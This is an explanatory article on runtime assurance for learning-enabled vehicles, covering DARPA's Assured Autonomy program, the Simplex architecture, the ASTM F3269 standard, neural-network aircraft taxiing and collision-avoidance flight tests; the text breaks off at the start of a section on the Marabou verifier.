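# Runtime assurance and Simplex architectures in DARPA's Assured Autonomy program

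## The DARPA program and the Simplex architecture

Assured Autonomy was a research program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range technology research for the US military. It dealt with vehicles that contain learning-enabled components (LECs), such as neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on data. In August 2017, *Assured Autonomy* (Neema, 2017) laid out the plan for prospective contractors, with work to run from 2018 to 2022. The plan included checks that engineers make before a vehicle enters service and runtime assurance (RTA), in which software monitors the vehicle as it operates and intervenes before safety is lost. Much of RTA descends from the Simplex architecture, a 1990s design in which a simple, verified controller can take over from a more capable but unverified one.

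### Why ordinary assurance fails for a learned component

Engineers who certify safety-critical software trace every requirement to the code that implements it, and every piece of code back to a requirement, so that they can spot functions nobody asked for. They also record which lines and branches their tests have run, because untested code indicates a missing test or unintended behaviour.

Engineers cannot trace each part of a neural network to a requirement, and measuring code coverage is nearly useless. The network's program is a short set of loops that multiply inputs by stored numbers (the weights), add up the results and pass them through a simple function. One camera image can run almost every line, so a handful of tests can reach full code coverage without showing what the network will do with the next image. The network's behaviour depends on the weights, and training spreads it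 over thousands or millions of them. No engineer can point to the weight that implements "stay on the taxiway", or find one that serves no requirement and should be removed.

Extensive testing is a poor substitute. Neema cited a 2016 RAND Corporation estimate that testing self-driving cars would take 11 billion miles, 500 years and $6 billion. Commercial aviation has a stricter standard. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues note in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2022) that a failure counts as "extremely improbable" at about one in a billion flight hours. Formal proof had not solved the problem when the program began. Neema's briefing listed existing model-based verification as working on systems of ten or more dimensions, but as "N/A" for any system with an LEC.

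### What DARPA set out to do

The program's stated aim was "continual assurance". According to DOT&E's *Assured Autonomy* (2022), a project page from the Pentagon's operational test office, engineers give this assurance provisionally at design time, then monitor, update and evaluate it in operation as the system and its surroundings change. The assurance is provisional because a proof about a neural network usually holds only under some condition, such as that the camera images resemble the training images. Neema called the result of such a proof "conditional evidence", and an onboard component then has to check whether the condition still holds.

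Neema divided the work into four technical areas. The first, Design for Assurance, covered tools for building and verifying systems with LECs before deployment. Runtime assurance belonged to the second, Assurance Monitoring and Control, which included monitors that enforce hard safety limits, detectors for drift between training data and operating conditions, and training methods that account for safety. Teams in this area were to get many of the conditions they monitored from the design-time teams and supply evidence to the third area, Dynamic Assurance. Researchers in that area were to build assurance cases (structured arguments from evidence to a safety claim) that a computer could re-evaluate during a mission. The fourth area supplied the vehicles and test problems.

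The schedule had three phases, of 18, 15 and 15 months, and Neema attached sample targets to each.

| Measure | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring overhead | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Dimensions that design-time verification can handle | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| LECs in the system | 1–2 | 2–4 | 4–6 |
| Items of conditional evidence in the assurance case | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Physical trials, relative to 10,000–100,000 at the outset | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

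Overhead here means the extra computing and other resources that monitoring uses, as a share of what the system normally uses. Neema marked the numbers as illustrative and asked proposers to devise their own measures, so a team that missed 30% in the second phase had not broken a contract term. The downward trend is still informative, because a monitor with 50% overhead is a laboratory tool, while one with 10% might fit on a vehicle's existing computers.

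DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (January 2020) describes first-phase demonstrations on three platforms: a Boeing test aircraft taxiing on an airfield, an Army off-road vehicle and a Northrop Grumman undersea vehicle. On the Army vehicle, researchers from HRL Laboratories ran a monitor that measured how far the real system had departed from the mathematical model behind their safety proofs, a fairly pure example of continual assurance. The account gives no overhead figure to compare with the 50% target, and no run counts or failure rates, so it supports little beyond the claim that the methods worked in demonstrations. Neema said that important work remained before real-world deployment.

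### Where Simplex came from

The Simplex architecture began as a way to upgrade feedback control and radar systems safely while they were running, even if the new software or hardware had faults. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) illustrate the wider need in industry with a factory manager who refused a proven process improvement because the last change to the control code had halted production. The usual protection, three computers that vote, made upgrades harder. If engineers upgrade one computer, the other two outvote it and the improvement has no effect. If they upgrade two and the new software has a bug, the two faulty computers outvote the one still working correctly.

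Sha and colleagues avoided this problem by monitoring the physical system under control, which engineers call the plant, to see whether it stayed away from states that cause damage or injury. They no longer compared the controllers' outputs, since two controllers may issue quite different commands that are both acceptable. In their demonstration, a personal computer balanced an inverted pendulum while members of the audience rewrote the control software and inserted any bugs they liked. The new code could improve the balancing but could not make it worse. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) applied the idea to a vapour deposition process in semiconductor manufacturing in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*.

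Lui Sha turned the engineering technique into a general principle in a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation Sha supervised, described the principle as combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. A later position paper by Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates it with sorting. Suppose programmers have verified a slow sorting program but cannot verify a fast one. To get a result that is always correct and usually quick, they can run the fast program under a timer, quickly check that its output is in order, and fall back on the slow program if the check fails.

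Control is harder than sorting because there is often no way to tell whether a steering command is correct. Sha's solution is to check what state the command would put the plant in. If the simple controller can still handle that state, the command may go ahead, whether or not it is correct. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on control laws from the older 747. When the normal controller is in use, the aircraft should stay within the envelope where the secondary one can keep it stable.

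### The parts and the switching rule

A Simplex design has four parts. The *advanced controller* provides the performance but is unverified; in Assured Autonomy it is, or contains, a learning-enabled component (LEC). The *fallback controller* is simple enough for engineers to verify and serves only to keep the plant safe. The *monitor* compares the plant's state with conditions fixed in advance. The *switch* selects which controller's command reaches the actuators.

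Everything then depends on two sets of states. The *safe set* contains every state that meets the safety requirements at this instant, such as every position in which a car is not touching a wall. The *recoverable set* is smaller. It contains the states from which the fallback controller, if it took over now, would keep the plant inside the safe set for ever. Hobbs and colleagues offer a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour: it has hit nothing, so it is in the safe set, but no braking can save it, so it is outside the recoverable set. (Terminology varies. Hobbs and colleagues reserve "safe set" for the recoverable states and call the larger set the "constraint set".)

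At regular intervals the system goes through the following steps:

1. The monitor reads the plant's state and the advanced controller's current command.
2. The monitor computes the reachable set, meaning every state the plant could enter before the next check, given its dynamics and their uncertainties.
3. If the whole reachable set lies inside the recoverable set, the advanced controller keeps control.
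4. If any part of it lies outside, the switch hands control to the fallback controller.

If the plant starts in a recoverable state, its safety follows by induction over the checks. Suppose the plant is in a recoverable state at some check. If the advanced controller passes, every state up to and including the one at the next check is recoverable and therefore safe. If the advanced controller fails, the fallback controller takes over from a recoverable state and, by the definition of such a state, keeps the plant safe from then on.

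The advanced controller can later regain control if it passes a new check. The fallback controller keeps a plant that starts in the recoverable set within that set, so the induction can then resume from wherever the recovery ends.

Yang, Islam and colleagues, in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, prove a slightly more permissive version. They require only that the states between two checks be safe and that every possible state at the next check be recoverable. This gives the advanced controller more freedom but no longer guarantees that the fallback controller can take over between checks.

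The proof does not depend on how the advanced controller works, so it holds for a neural network, a human pilot or a random number generator. Hobbs and colleagues point out that verification therefore gets no harder as the advanced controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it when they change that controller. This is most of the appeal for a network that its developers retrain every few months. They add that RTA is no substitute for having some confidence in the advanced controller. Simplex keeps the vehicle safe even with a terrible controller, but the vehicle will spend its time in fallback instead of doing its task.

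### A stopping vehicle

In an example with invented numbers, a vehicle is driving towards an obstacle, and its fallback controller only brakes, at 2 m/s². Braking starts 0.5 s after the switch to the fallback controller, and the vehicle holds its speed until then. From speed v, it covers 0.5v metres during the delay and v²/4 metres while braking, so the recoverable set consists of all states in which the distance to the obstacle is at least 0.5v + v²/4.

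The stopping distance is 5 + 25 = 30 m at 10 m/s and 2.5 + 6.25 = 8.75 m at 5 m/s. Halving the speed cuts the distance by more than two thirds, so a monitor with a fixed trigger distance would act too late for a fast vehicle or needlessly early for a slow one.

The switch must act somewhat before 30 m because the rule concerns the states reachable before the next check. If the checks come every 0.2 s and the advanced controller could accelerate at up to 1 m/s² between them, a vehicle now at 10 m/s could travel 2.02 m and reach 10.2 m/s by the next check. It would then need 31.11 m to stop. The switch therefore takes control from the advanced controller at any distance under about 33.1 m. More frequent checks would shrink the extra 3 m but require more computing.

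### Finding the recoverable set, and the cost of caution

Few real vehicles have a recoverable set that can be written in one line of algebra. Yang and colleagues find theirs with a barrier certificate, a function that is positive at every unsafe state, zero or negative at every starting state, and never increases while the fallback controller is in charge. A plant that starts where the function is zero or negative therefore never reaches an unsafe state under that controller. If engineers can't find such a function, they can simulate the fallback controller forward from a given state and accept that state if the simulated plant stays safe and reaches a condition they already trust, such as a standstill. Computing reachable sets on board while the vehicle moves is a separate research problem.

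Either way, the computed set tends to be smaller than the true one. In one of two case studies, Yang and colleagues had a car brake for a stop sign at position 11.3, and they found a valid certificate only by treating the sign as 1.3 units nearer. They tried the rule on arbitrary acceleration commands, which supports the mathematics, but they did not test how it behaves with a real LEC.

This kind of caution has drawbacks, as the clearest operational success of RTA shows. The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System rolls the wings level and pulls up when it predicts a crash, with a human pilot in the role of the advanced controller. Hobbs and colleagues report that in May 2016 it saved a student who had lost consciousness in a high-speed turn. Its designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, behind doing no harm and not interfering. They designed the system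 to act only when less than 1.5 seconds remained to avoid the ground, a figure based on tests of when pilots felt the need to pull up. One pilot told researchers that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

### What the guarantee assumes

The induction is valid, so if a Simplex system fails, one of the induction's premises was false. The first premise is that the model of the plant is correct. On a wet surface where the vehicle from the illustration brakes at only 1 m/s², it needs 55 m to stop from 10 m/s. If the switch acts at 30 m, the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s, even though every component worked as designed. Engineers can design for the worst braking rate in an expected range, but the switch then acts earlier on every surface. Damage is harder to allow for because it can take the plant outside any range they planned for. Wang, Hovakimyan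 and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change the dynamics so much that the original Simplex design no longer works, and they propose a modified architecture for that case.

Delay must also have a known upper bound. Yang and colleagues require the monitor to finish its reachability calculation within one checking interval, and the stopping distance must account for any lag in the switch or the actuators, like the half second above. The program's overhead targets therefore also affect safety, because a monitor that competes with a neural network for the same processor may finish its check late.

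The fallback controller must work when it is needed. Sha divides this requirement into protection from faults in the unverified software, on-time execution, and correct operation despite every fault the designers chose to consider. Yang and colleagues assume reliable hardware. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a design that wraps Simplex around deep neural networks. It provides more protection by partitioning the processor's cache and reserving memory bandwidth, so that software in one partition interferes less with software in another. Its developers tested it on an inverted pendulum and a small rover.

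The remaining premise, an accurate estimate of the plant's state, is the hardest to meet with LECs. Sha and colleagues assumed in 1995 that the plant's state was observable, which is reasonable for a pendulum with a sensor on its pivot. If the speedometer in the illustration reads 9 m/s when the true speed is 10, the monitor computes a stopping distance of 24.75 m and acts more than 5 m too late. A vehicle that uses a neural network to estimate its position from camera images can have far larger errors, and the advanced controller, the monitor and the fallback controller may all use the same wrong position. Simplex protects against a bad controller, but protecting against bad perception requires either a second source of state information that does not depend on the network or a way to recognise when the network's output is unreliable.

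## Aircraft taxiing under the ASTM F3269 standard

Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, worked on this perception problem in the program's first phase with Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota. The team built a runtime assurance system around Boeing's Deep Taxi platform, which uses a neural network to estimate the position of the runway or taxiway centreline from camera images and guide the steering. If the network is wrong, the aircraft may roll off the pavement.

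The team based its design on the 2017 edition of F3269, a standard for limiting the behaviour of aircraft functions that engineers cannot assure by the usual methods. ASTM International, a body that publishes voluntary technical standards, revised it in 2021, keeping the same basic architecture but defining its parts more precisely.

### Roles in the standard and in the aircraft

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) divides a runtime assurance system into five roles. The *Complex Function* is the unassured part and corresponds to the advanced controller of a Simplex design. The other four must be assured, meaning there is evidence that they were developed with sufficient rigor.

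The *Input Manager* checks data before the other assured parts use them. It rejects or marks impossible values, such as a compass heading above 360 degrees, and compares independent measurements using known models of behaviour. It must also report the accuracy and delay of the data it passes on. The *Safety Monitor* looks for misbehaviour and chooses which function should be in control. The *RTA Switch* carries out that choice and ensures that commands come from exactly one source at a time. A *Recovery Function* takes over when the Complex Function misbehaves, and may use only data passed on by the Input Manager. Simplex has no counterpart to the Input Manager, whose checks address the assumption that the system's estimate of its own state is accurate.

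*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) equates the Complex Function with the neural network. The other roles match the taxiing system's components less closely. Several monitors estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline without using the network. A monitor selector picks the estimate with the highest confidence, and a contingency manager uses it to command NORMAL, SLOW or HALT. Together these components serve as the Safety Monitor.

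The design has no second steering controller. Its recovery functions slow the aircraft or bring it to a full stop (HALT), and only HALT makes the outcome independent of the network. The network evidently keeps steering at the lower speed, because slowing down is partly meant to give it time to improve its estimate.

### Three estimates of one distance

The preferred monitor estimates the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline, known as the cross-track error, by adding up the GPS velocity signal over time. Any error in the velocity therefore accumulates. For example, a constant error of 0.05 m/s puts the estimate off by 3 m after a minute.

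A second monitor finds the painted centreline in camera images by conventional edge and pattern detection. The selector uses it when GPS is unavailable or has the larger error, and the system also uses its result to reset the GPS position. The third monitor is for when neither of the others is available. It integrates accelerations from the aircraft's inertial sensors twice to get a distance, so its errors grow even faster. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² becomes a position error of 0.5 m after 10 seconds and 18 m after a minute, so this monitor is only suitable for short outages.

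These methods are not fully independent. The vision monitor corrects the GPS position, and the inertial monitor starts from the better of the other two estimates. If the vision software identified another painted line as the centreline with high confidence, the error could spread to all three position estimates. The vision monitor and the network also use camera images, so glare could cause errors in both at once.

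A fourth monitor checks whether the network's current images resemble its training data. Cofer uses it only to let the system recover from a SLOW or HALT, and leaves the decision to intervene to the position monitors. Cofer does not explain this choice, but there are good reasons for it. Once the aircraft has stopped, the position monitors cannot show whether the network has become reliable again, so the system needs to check the network before the aircraft moves off. If that check wrongly passes a bad network, the position monitors can stop the aircraft again. Safety then does not depend on judging whether images are familiar, which is much harder to verify than arithmetic on GPS velocities.

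### Allowing for delay

Designers who follow F3269 set two limits. The outer limit, called the *predefined bounds*, keeps the aircraft safe, and ASTM counts any violation of it as a failure of the whole runtime assurance system. When the aircraft crosses the inner limit, the *Safety Monitor Trigger Threshold*, a Recovery Function takes over. It may bring the aircraft back inside the threshold, after which the Complex Function can resume, or hold the aircraft safely between the two limits.

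The gap between the limits has to allow enough time for the whole recovery process. In the 2017 edition, ASTM divided this time into the delay in processing sensor data, the delay in deciding and switching, the delay before the Recovery Function begins to act, and the time the recovery itself takes. Designers could add a safety buffer.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an aircraft must stay within 10 m of the centreline. It is taxiing at 10 m/s on a slightly wrong heading that carries it sideways at 0.5 m/s. The delays total 0.6 s, and the brakes then stop the aircraft in 5 s. It drifts 0.3 m during the delays and another 1.25 m while braking, as its sideways speed falls steadily to zero. If the position estimate may be off by 1 m, the threshold must lie no more than 7.45 m from the centreline.

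At 5 m/s on the same heading, the total drift is about 0.46 m, and the threshold can move out to about 8.54 m. An aircraft that slows down early can go nearer the edge before it has to stop, which gives the network longer to correct the heading. Cofer adds that the monitors have more time to reduce their uncertainty, as the GPS monitor would when the vision monitor next gets a clear view of the centreline. The contingency manager accounts for both the aircraft's current position and where it would stop.

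The SLOW command is meant to avoid unnecessary stops on the runway. The team treated avoiding these stops as a safety requirement, along with staying on the pavement. Without SLOW, every doubtful estimate would trigger HALT and stop the aircraft on a runway where others may need to land.

### How good the safety components must be, and where they work

Monitors can make up for a lack of assurance in the network only if engineers can trust the monitors. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, explain the rule that the group revising the standard intended. The applicant determines what level of assurance the Complex Function's task requires, then meets that level when developing the components that bound the function. If steering the aircraft requires level A, the most stringent, then the monitor, switch and Recovery Function need level A too.

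The published text is less rigid. ASTM requires whatever level the larger system's specification sets, and recommends basing that level on the hazard that a failure of the Complex Function would create. Either way, much of the assurance work moves from the network to the components around it.

The 2021 edition also requires designers to calculate *RTA System Coverage*, the set of operating conditions in which the protection exists. For each Recovery Function, engineers find the set of conditions in which they can assure at design time that it will keep the aircraft safe. Call these sets R₁, R₂ and so on. For each monitor, they find the conditions in which they can assure that it will detect misbehaviour, M₁, M₂ and so on. The coverage C is then

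C = (R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …)

A condition belongs to the set C only if at least one monitor and at least one Recovery Function work under that condition. Designers must ensure that the system operates only under conditions in C.

In the taxiing system, the GPS monitor might work on open stretches of runway and the vision monitor wherever the markings are clear. Both could fail where the paint is worn beside a tall hangar, and the system would then rely on the inertial monitor for a few seconds. On ice, all three monitors might work, but the condition would still lie outside C if HALT could not stop the aircraft in time. Nagarajan and colleagues say designers can address a gap in coverage by developing another monitor or Recovery Function, or by forbidding operation there.

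### Tests with badly trained networks

To test the monitors, the team needed networks that would fail. Cofer reports that the researchers trained one network only on morning images and ran it at 16:00, when the light and shadows are different. They trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at 12:00.

Cofer first showed the morning-only network without the monitors, as an example of unsafe or unexpected behaviour. With the monitors added, the monitoring system intervened and kept the aircraft safe. It did the same with the afternoon-only network, issuing SLOW and HALT commands based on the predicted cross-track error.

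The fault was realistic, since developers can easily leave some lighting conditions out of their training images. The tests support the claim that the mechanism works against this kind of fault, but they give little evidence of how reliably it works. Cofer does not report how many runs the team made, how far the aircraft strayed or how often it stopped needlessly, and without the last figure nobody can judge how well the design balanced its two requirements. The researchers also put the fault in the network each time. Cofer reports no runs with a GPS outage or a misread centreline, which would have tested the selector.

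### What the team proved and what it assumed

The team had stronger evidence for the decision logic than a handful of tests, because they wrote formal specifications for the monitor selector and the contingency manager, then used software tools to synthesise both components from those specifications, with proofs of correctness. A programming error in the rule for choosing between GPS and vision, for example, should therefore be impossible.

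The researchers also modelled the architecture and used the AGREE tool to verify contracts between its components. Each contract has the form "if the inputs meet these assumptions, the outputs will meet these guarantees". They used another tool, Resolute, to build an assurance case that combined the proofs with arguments about the diversity of the monitors and the choice of recovery actions.

The proofs cover the logic and assume that the physical figures are correct. These include braking profiles, a runway database, the camera's calibration and estimates of other sources of error. If the GPS monitor reports an error of 1 m when the true error is 4 m, the selector may follow its specification exactly and still choose the worse estimate. HALT may come too late if the pavement is more slippery than the braking profile allows for. Engineers can establish these figures only by measurement, and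 they need to add margins for conditions they did not measure.

### Are the monitors simpler than the network?

Cofer questioned whether engineers can define monitors and a safety backup that are easier to verify than the network. If they can't, runtime assurance only replaces one component they cannot verify with another.

For taxiing, the backup and monitors are mostly easy to verify. The backup is very simple because an aircraft on the ground can stop. The GPS and inertial monitors do arithmetic that engineers can trace to requirements and test by ordinary methods.

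It is less clear that the vision monitor can be verified. Engineers can read its code, but showing that its edge detection finds the right line on wet, worn or shadowed pavement may be nearly as hard as showing the same for the network. To calculate the monitor's coverage, they would have to define "clear markings" precisely enough to test. Cofer describes the monitors' algorithms as "verified (or verifiable)", so it is unclear how much of this work the team had done.

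An aircraft with a trustworthy GPS estimate could steer by GPS, so it arguably does not need the network on an open runway with good reception. The network is most useful where GPS is poor, but there the monitoring depends on the vision software or on a few seconds of inertial data. The design therefore addresses Cofer's question best where GPS is good and the network is least necessary.

The answer also depends on the aircraft being able to stop. In the second phase, the team worked on collision avoidance in the air, where an aircraft cannot stop. That design included a separate avoidance function as the baseline, and its safety goal held only under assumptions about how other traffic would behave.

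### What changed in the 2021 edition

ASTM published F3269 in 2017 as *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft*. The revision dropped "unmanned" from the title.

| | 2017 edition | 2021 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Unmanned aircraft; other aviation at the regulator's discretion | Written for unmanned aircraft; may also suit crewed aircraft and ground systems |
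| Complex Function | Software whose behaviour is hard to predict | Any hardware or software without accepted design assurance |
| What the Safety Monitor observes | The state of the vehicle | The Complex Function's output, the switch's output, the behaviour of the larger system, or a combination |
| Several monitors | No specific provision | Permitted, with an arbitrator to resolve conflicts |
| Coverage calculation | None | Mandatory |
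| Partitioning the Complex Function from the safety components | Mandatory | Recommended |
| Keeping recovery commands simple | Recommended | No equivalent recommendation |

The Collins design went beyond the 2017 text by using several monitors, and its selector does much the same job as the arbitrator in the later edition. Its three position monitors observe the vehicle's state, as the first edition assumed. The monitor that checks the network's input images does not fit neatly into either edition. The 2021 edition lets designers monitor the Complex Function's output directly, but does not list the function's inputs among the things to monitor. A designer could add an input check, but would still need one of the listed kinds of monitoring to comply.

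Monitoring the output directly can catch a bad command before the aircraft responds to it. But commands are still hard to judge, which is why Sha checked the plant's state instead.

The last two rows of the table show where the standard became less strict, which bears on Cofer's question. Under the first edition, manufacturers were to keep recovery commands as simple as practicable and separate the safety components from the Complex Function. The second edition gives designers more freedom on both points, so the justification for a complicated backup or a shared processor depends more on their safety assessment.

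### What compliance gives an applicant

According to ASTM, designers comply with F3269 by deriving requirements from it and writing them into the specification of the larger system, where accepted engineering practices can be used to verify them. Compliance does not certify an aircraft. ASTM expected the 2017 edition to become "an acceptable, but not the only, means of compliance" for approving unmanned aircraft, and stressed that the applicant and the aviation authority should agree on which standards to use. Four years later, ASTM acknowledged that there was still no accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial unmanned aircraft with complex functions.

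An applicant gains a published architecture for building a safety argument and a way to use parts that lack the usual aviation evidence, such as mature automotive components. The revision also aims to let developers upgrade the Complex Function after certification with few changes to the approval. Cofer had described a similar goal, that the US Federal Aviation Administration would accept monitors built to the standard as sufficient for changing the Complex Function without recertifying the vehicle.

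The applicant still has to convince the authority that the bounds, coverage and error estimates are right for the particular aircraft. The standard does not cover hardware and software integration, so the applicant must deal with it separately. ASTM also advises designers not to use runtime assurance to make up for a poorly designed Complex Function. The taxiing tests used deliberately bad networks to exercise the monitors, but a product that depended on its monitors so heavily would go against that advice.

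The 2021 edition is still current. ASTM lists it as active, and a contents list from the Japanese Standards Association includes it in the 2026 volume of ASTM's annual book of standards.

### Recent use of the standard and new taxi tests

Shield AI, a US defence company, is working towards compliance with the 2021 edition. *Resilient Shield* (Logan, 2025) describes a multi-monitor system that sits between the company's autonomy software, Hivemind, and the aircraft's flight control software. It monitors Hivemind's commands and intervenes if they would cause a collision with the ground or another aircraft.

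The company tested it in three steps in 2025. In June, the ground-collision monitor flew on a Cessna 170 and issued "Pull Up" alerts for simulated terrain. In August, on a remote-control aircraft, Hivemind planned a route into simulated terrain and the monitor intervened to prevent the impact. In November, on a Bearhawk 5, the company added separation from other aircraft and flew four types of encounter. It also flew a case in which traffic on one side and terrain ahead left only a climbing left turn. This case tests arbitration, because a manoeuvre that avoids one hazard may lead into the other. Logan reports no approval from a regulator. The company planned to offer the system to customers by mid-2026.

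Shield AI's partner in this work is Level 5 Autonomy Labs, led by Mark Skoog, who spent decades at NASA working on automatic collision avoidance and multi-monitor designs. Nagarajan and colleagues credit research by Skoog and others with influencing the standard's requirements for several monitors.

Boeing has also returned to automated taxiing. Boeing (2025) describes tests with NASA in California in which a single-engine Cessna Caravan taxied while its pilots kept their hands mostly off the controls. Engineers in a trailer transcribed air traffic control instructions and sent them digitally to the aircraft, where the automatic system combined them with sensor data to steer. Warwick's *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* reports that Boeing demonstrated taxi and runway safety systems based on machine learning in a joint project with the European Union Aviation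 Safety Agency to establish regulatory requirements for safety-related AI.

Boeing's account does not mention Assured Autonomy or F3269. It also describes a different division of labour from the Collins design. Pilots would constantly monitor the aircraft and its surroundings while the automatic system steered, much as they do with an autopilot in flight.

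## A flight test of neural-network collision avoidance

For the airborne problem in the program's second phase, Boeing built a neural network that plans a route around another aircraft, and Collins Aerospace built the runtime assurance that decides whether to use that route. The team flew the two systems together in 2021.

Regulators have already accepted two automatic systems for preventing mid-air collisions, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System and its successor, ACAS X (reviewed in Katz 2025). Boeing's planner is meant to act earlier, changing the route soon enough that the two aircraft never come within a set distance of each other, which is known as remaining well clear.

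### Boeing's planner

*Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary, 2023) describes how Boeing trained the network by reinforcement learning. In this method, a network tries actions in a simulation, and training reinforces those that earn rewards. Boeing's simulation was a flat square 20 km across, containing the controlled aircraft and one other, the intruder. Both started on a circle and flew towards its centre, so that their paths would usually conflict.

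At each one-second step, the network received eight numbers: the speed and heading of both aircraft, and the distance and direction to the intruder and to the point where the aircraft should rejoin its route. It then chose a turn and a change of speed. In each encounter, the network gained 100 points if the aircraft stayed at least 1,000 m from the intruder and returned to its route. It lost 10 points if the aircraft kept its distance but missed the route, and 100 if the aircraft came too close. Training ran for about a million encounters, or three years of simulated flying.

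The real aircraft was a Cessna 208 Caravan. The team gave the simulated aircraft tighter limits so that the Caravan could fly whatever the network learned. For example, the simulated aircraft could turn at most 3° per second, while the Caravan can turn at 5°. Osipychev and colleagues say this guarantees a feasible route, meaning one the Caravan can follow. It doesn't guarantee that the route keeps the Caravan clear of the intruder.

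Feeding the network's commands directly to the aircraft's controls caused oscillations, because the real aircraft does not respond exactly as the simulated one does. The planner instead runs the network and the simple simulation forward together and records where the simulated aircraft goes. This produces a list of 20 waypoints, 20 seconds apart, with the last one taken from the original route. The planner generates this 400-second plan in under 60 milliseconds, and the aircraft's existing controller flies it. Because the plan is made in advance, software can check the whole route before the aircraft makes its first turn.

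### The 98% success rate

Osipychev and colleagues ran the planner through more than 10,000 simulated encounters with random starting conditions. In 98% of them, the aircraft avoided the intruder and returned to its route. In the other 2%, at least 200 encounters, the aircraft could not return to its route while keeping a safe distance.

They found that the aircraft had started too close to the intruder in the unresolved cases, and judged that in most of them the conflict was inevitable. A better planner might have avoided the remaining failures, but they do not count these separately.

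The success rate also depends on the mix of encounters. In training, the network's average score settled at 75, which means it succeeded in at most 87.5% of encounters if only the three rewards above counted. The training encounters may have been harder, or the random actions the network tries while learning may have lowered the score.

Osipychev and colleagues concluded that the planner fails too often to be used without a safety layer. More simulation would not remove that need. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, point out that simulations cover a finite number of encounters and so cannot guarantee correct behaviour in the rest. Even 10,000 random encounters without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate was below about 3 in 10,000.

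### Choosing between two plans

Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, sets out the safety layer that Collins built. It works as follows:

1. The aircraft receives the intruder's position by ADS-B, a system in which aircraft broadcast their own positions by radio. A detect-and-avoid unit raises an alert if a conflict is developing.
2. The neural-network planner proposes a route, and a separate backup planner proposes another.
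3. The assurance software predicts the intruder's path, and the aircraft's own path under each plan.
4. It assesses whether the aircraft would stay well clear under each plan.
5. A selector picks one of the plans, and the aircraft's autonomous executive carries it out.

In the terms of ASTM F3269, the neural-network planner is the Complex Function and the backup planner is the Recovery Function.

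Cofer does not give the formula or thresholds for step 4, but *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes a typical test. Let **s** be the intruder's horizontal position relative to the aircraft and **v** its relative velocity. If neither aircraft turns, they will be closest after a time t, at a distance d:

t = −(**s** · **v**) / |**v**|²  d = |**s** + t**v**|

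A horizontal violation occurs if the aircraft are already closer than a threshold distance, or if d, their distance at closest approach, is below that threshold and the time until closest approach is below a threshold time. For example, an intruder 6 km ahead and 800 m to one side, closing at 120 m/s, will be closest in 50 seconds, at 800 m. With thresholds of 1,000 m and 60 seconds, that already counts as a violation. For a route with turns, the software must repeat the calculation for each straight leg.

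A Simplex monitor predicts only as far as its next check, often a fraction of a second away. The plan selector instead compares complete routes lasting minutes, so it can reject a bad route before the aircraft flies any of it. It can also determine that the backup route is worse. However, safety then depends on a much longer prediction.

Unlike Simplex, plan selection also does not keep the vehicle inside a recoverable set. The plan selector checks the backup route only from the aircraft's position at the time of the decision. If the chosen plan goes wrong two minutes later, the aircraft is no longer where that route begins. Osipychev and colleagues describe a monitor that tracks how far the aircraft has strayed from its predicted path and either requests a new plan or switches to a backup mode. However, the original check does not ensure that a safe plan will exist when the monitor intervenes.

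*Multi-Agent gatekeeper* (2025) describes a way to close this gap. Each candidate route follows the preferred plan until a chosen switch time and then a backup route, which must lead to a set of states where a controller can keep the vehicle safe indefinitely. If the system accepts only candidates that are safe throughout, the vehicle always has an escape route that starts from where it will actually be. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) showed that runtime checks can replace advance proof that the fallback controller is safe, which would help with an elaborate backup planner that may be hard to verify.

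### What the team flew

The flight demonstration took place at Grant County International Airport in Washington State, with the Caravan as the test aircraft and a second aircraft as the intruder. It showed that the planner and the assurance software could work together on a real aircraft during staged encounters.

The team presented the flight test at an avionics conference in September 2022. Public accounts omit how many encounters the aircraft flew, how close those encounters were, and how often the selector rejected the network's plan. The rejection rate matters most for judging the network, because the backup planner may have been responsible for a safe encounter.

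Osipychev and colleagues also report four test encounters, in which the intruder crossed from the left, crossed from the right, approached head-on or flew the same course. Each time, the aircraft's controller followed the planned waypoints and corrected for errors in position and timing. These encounters were evidently simulated, since the researchers left the flight data to a separate paper.

By May 2023, Cofer was presenting a wider set of scenarios but did not specify whether the team had flown or simulated them. In one, the team used a deliberately defective network, much as in the taxiing tests, to give the selector a bad plan. Another added a moving weather cell, so the route had to avoid two moving hazards at once. In a third, the system replanned during the encounter to extend the period that its safety assessment covered. Cofer gave no success rates.

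### What the Marabou verifier found

In 2023, a team that included Cofer and Osipychev examined one of the collision-avoidance networks with Marabou, a program that either finds an input that makes a network break a stated rule or proves that none exists.

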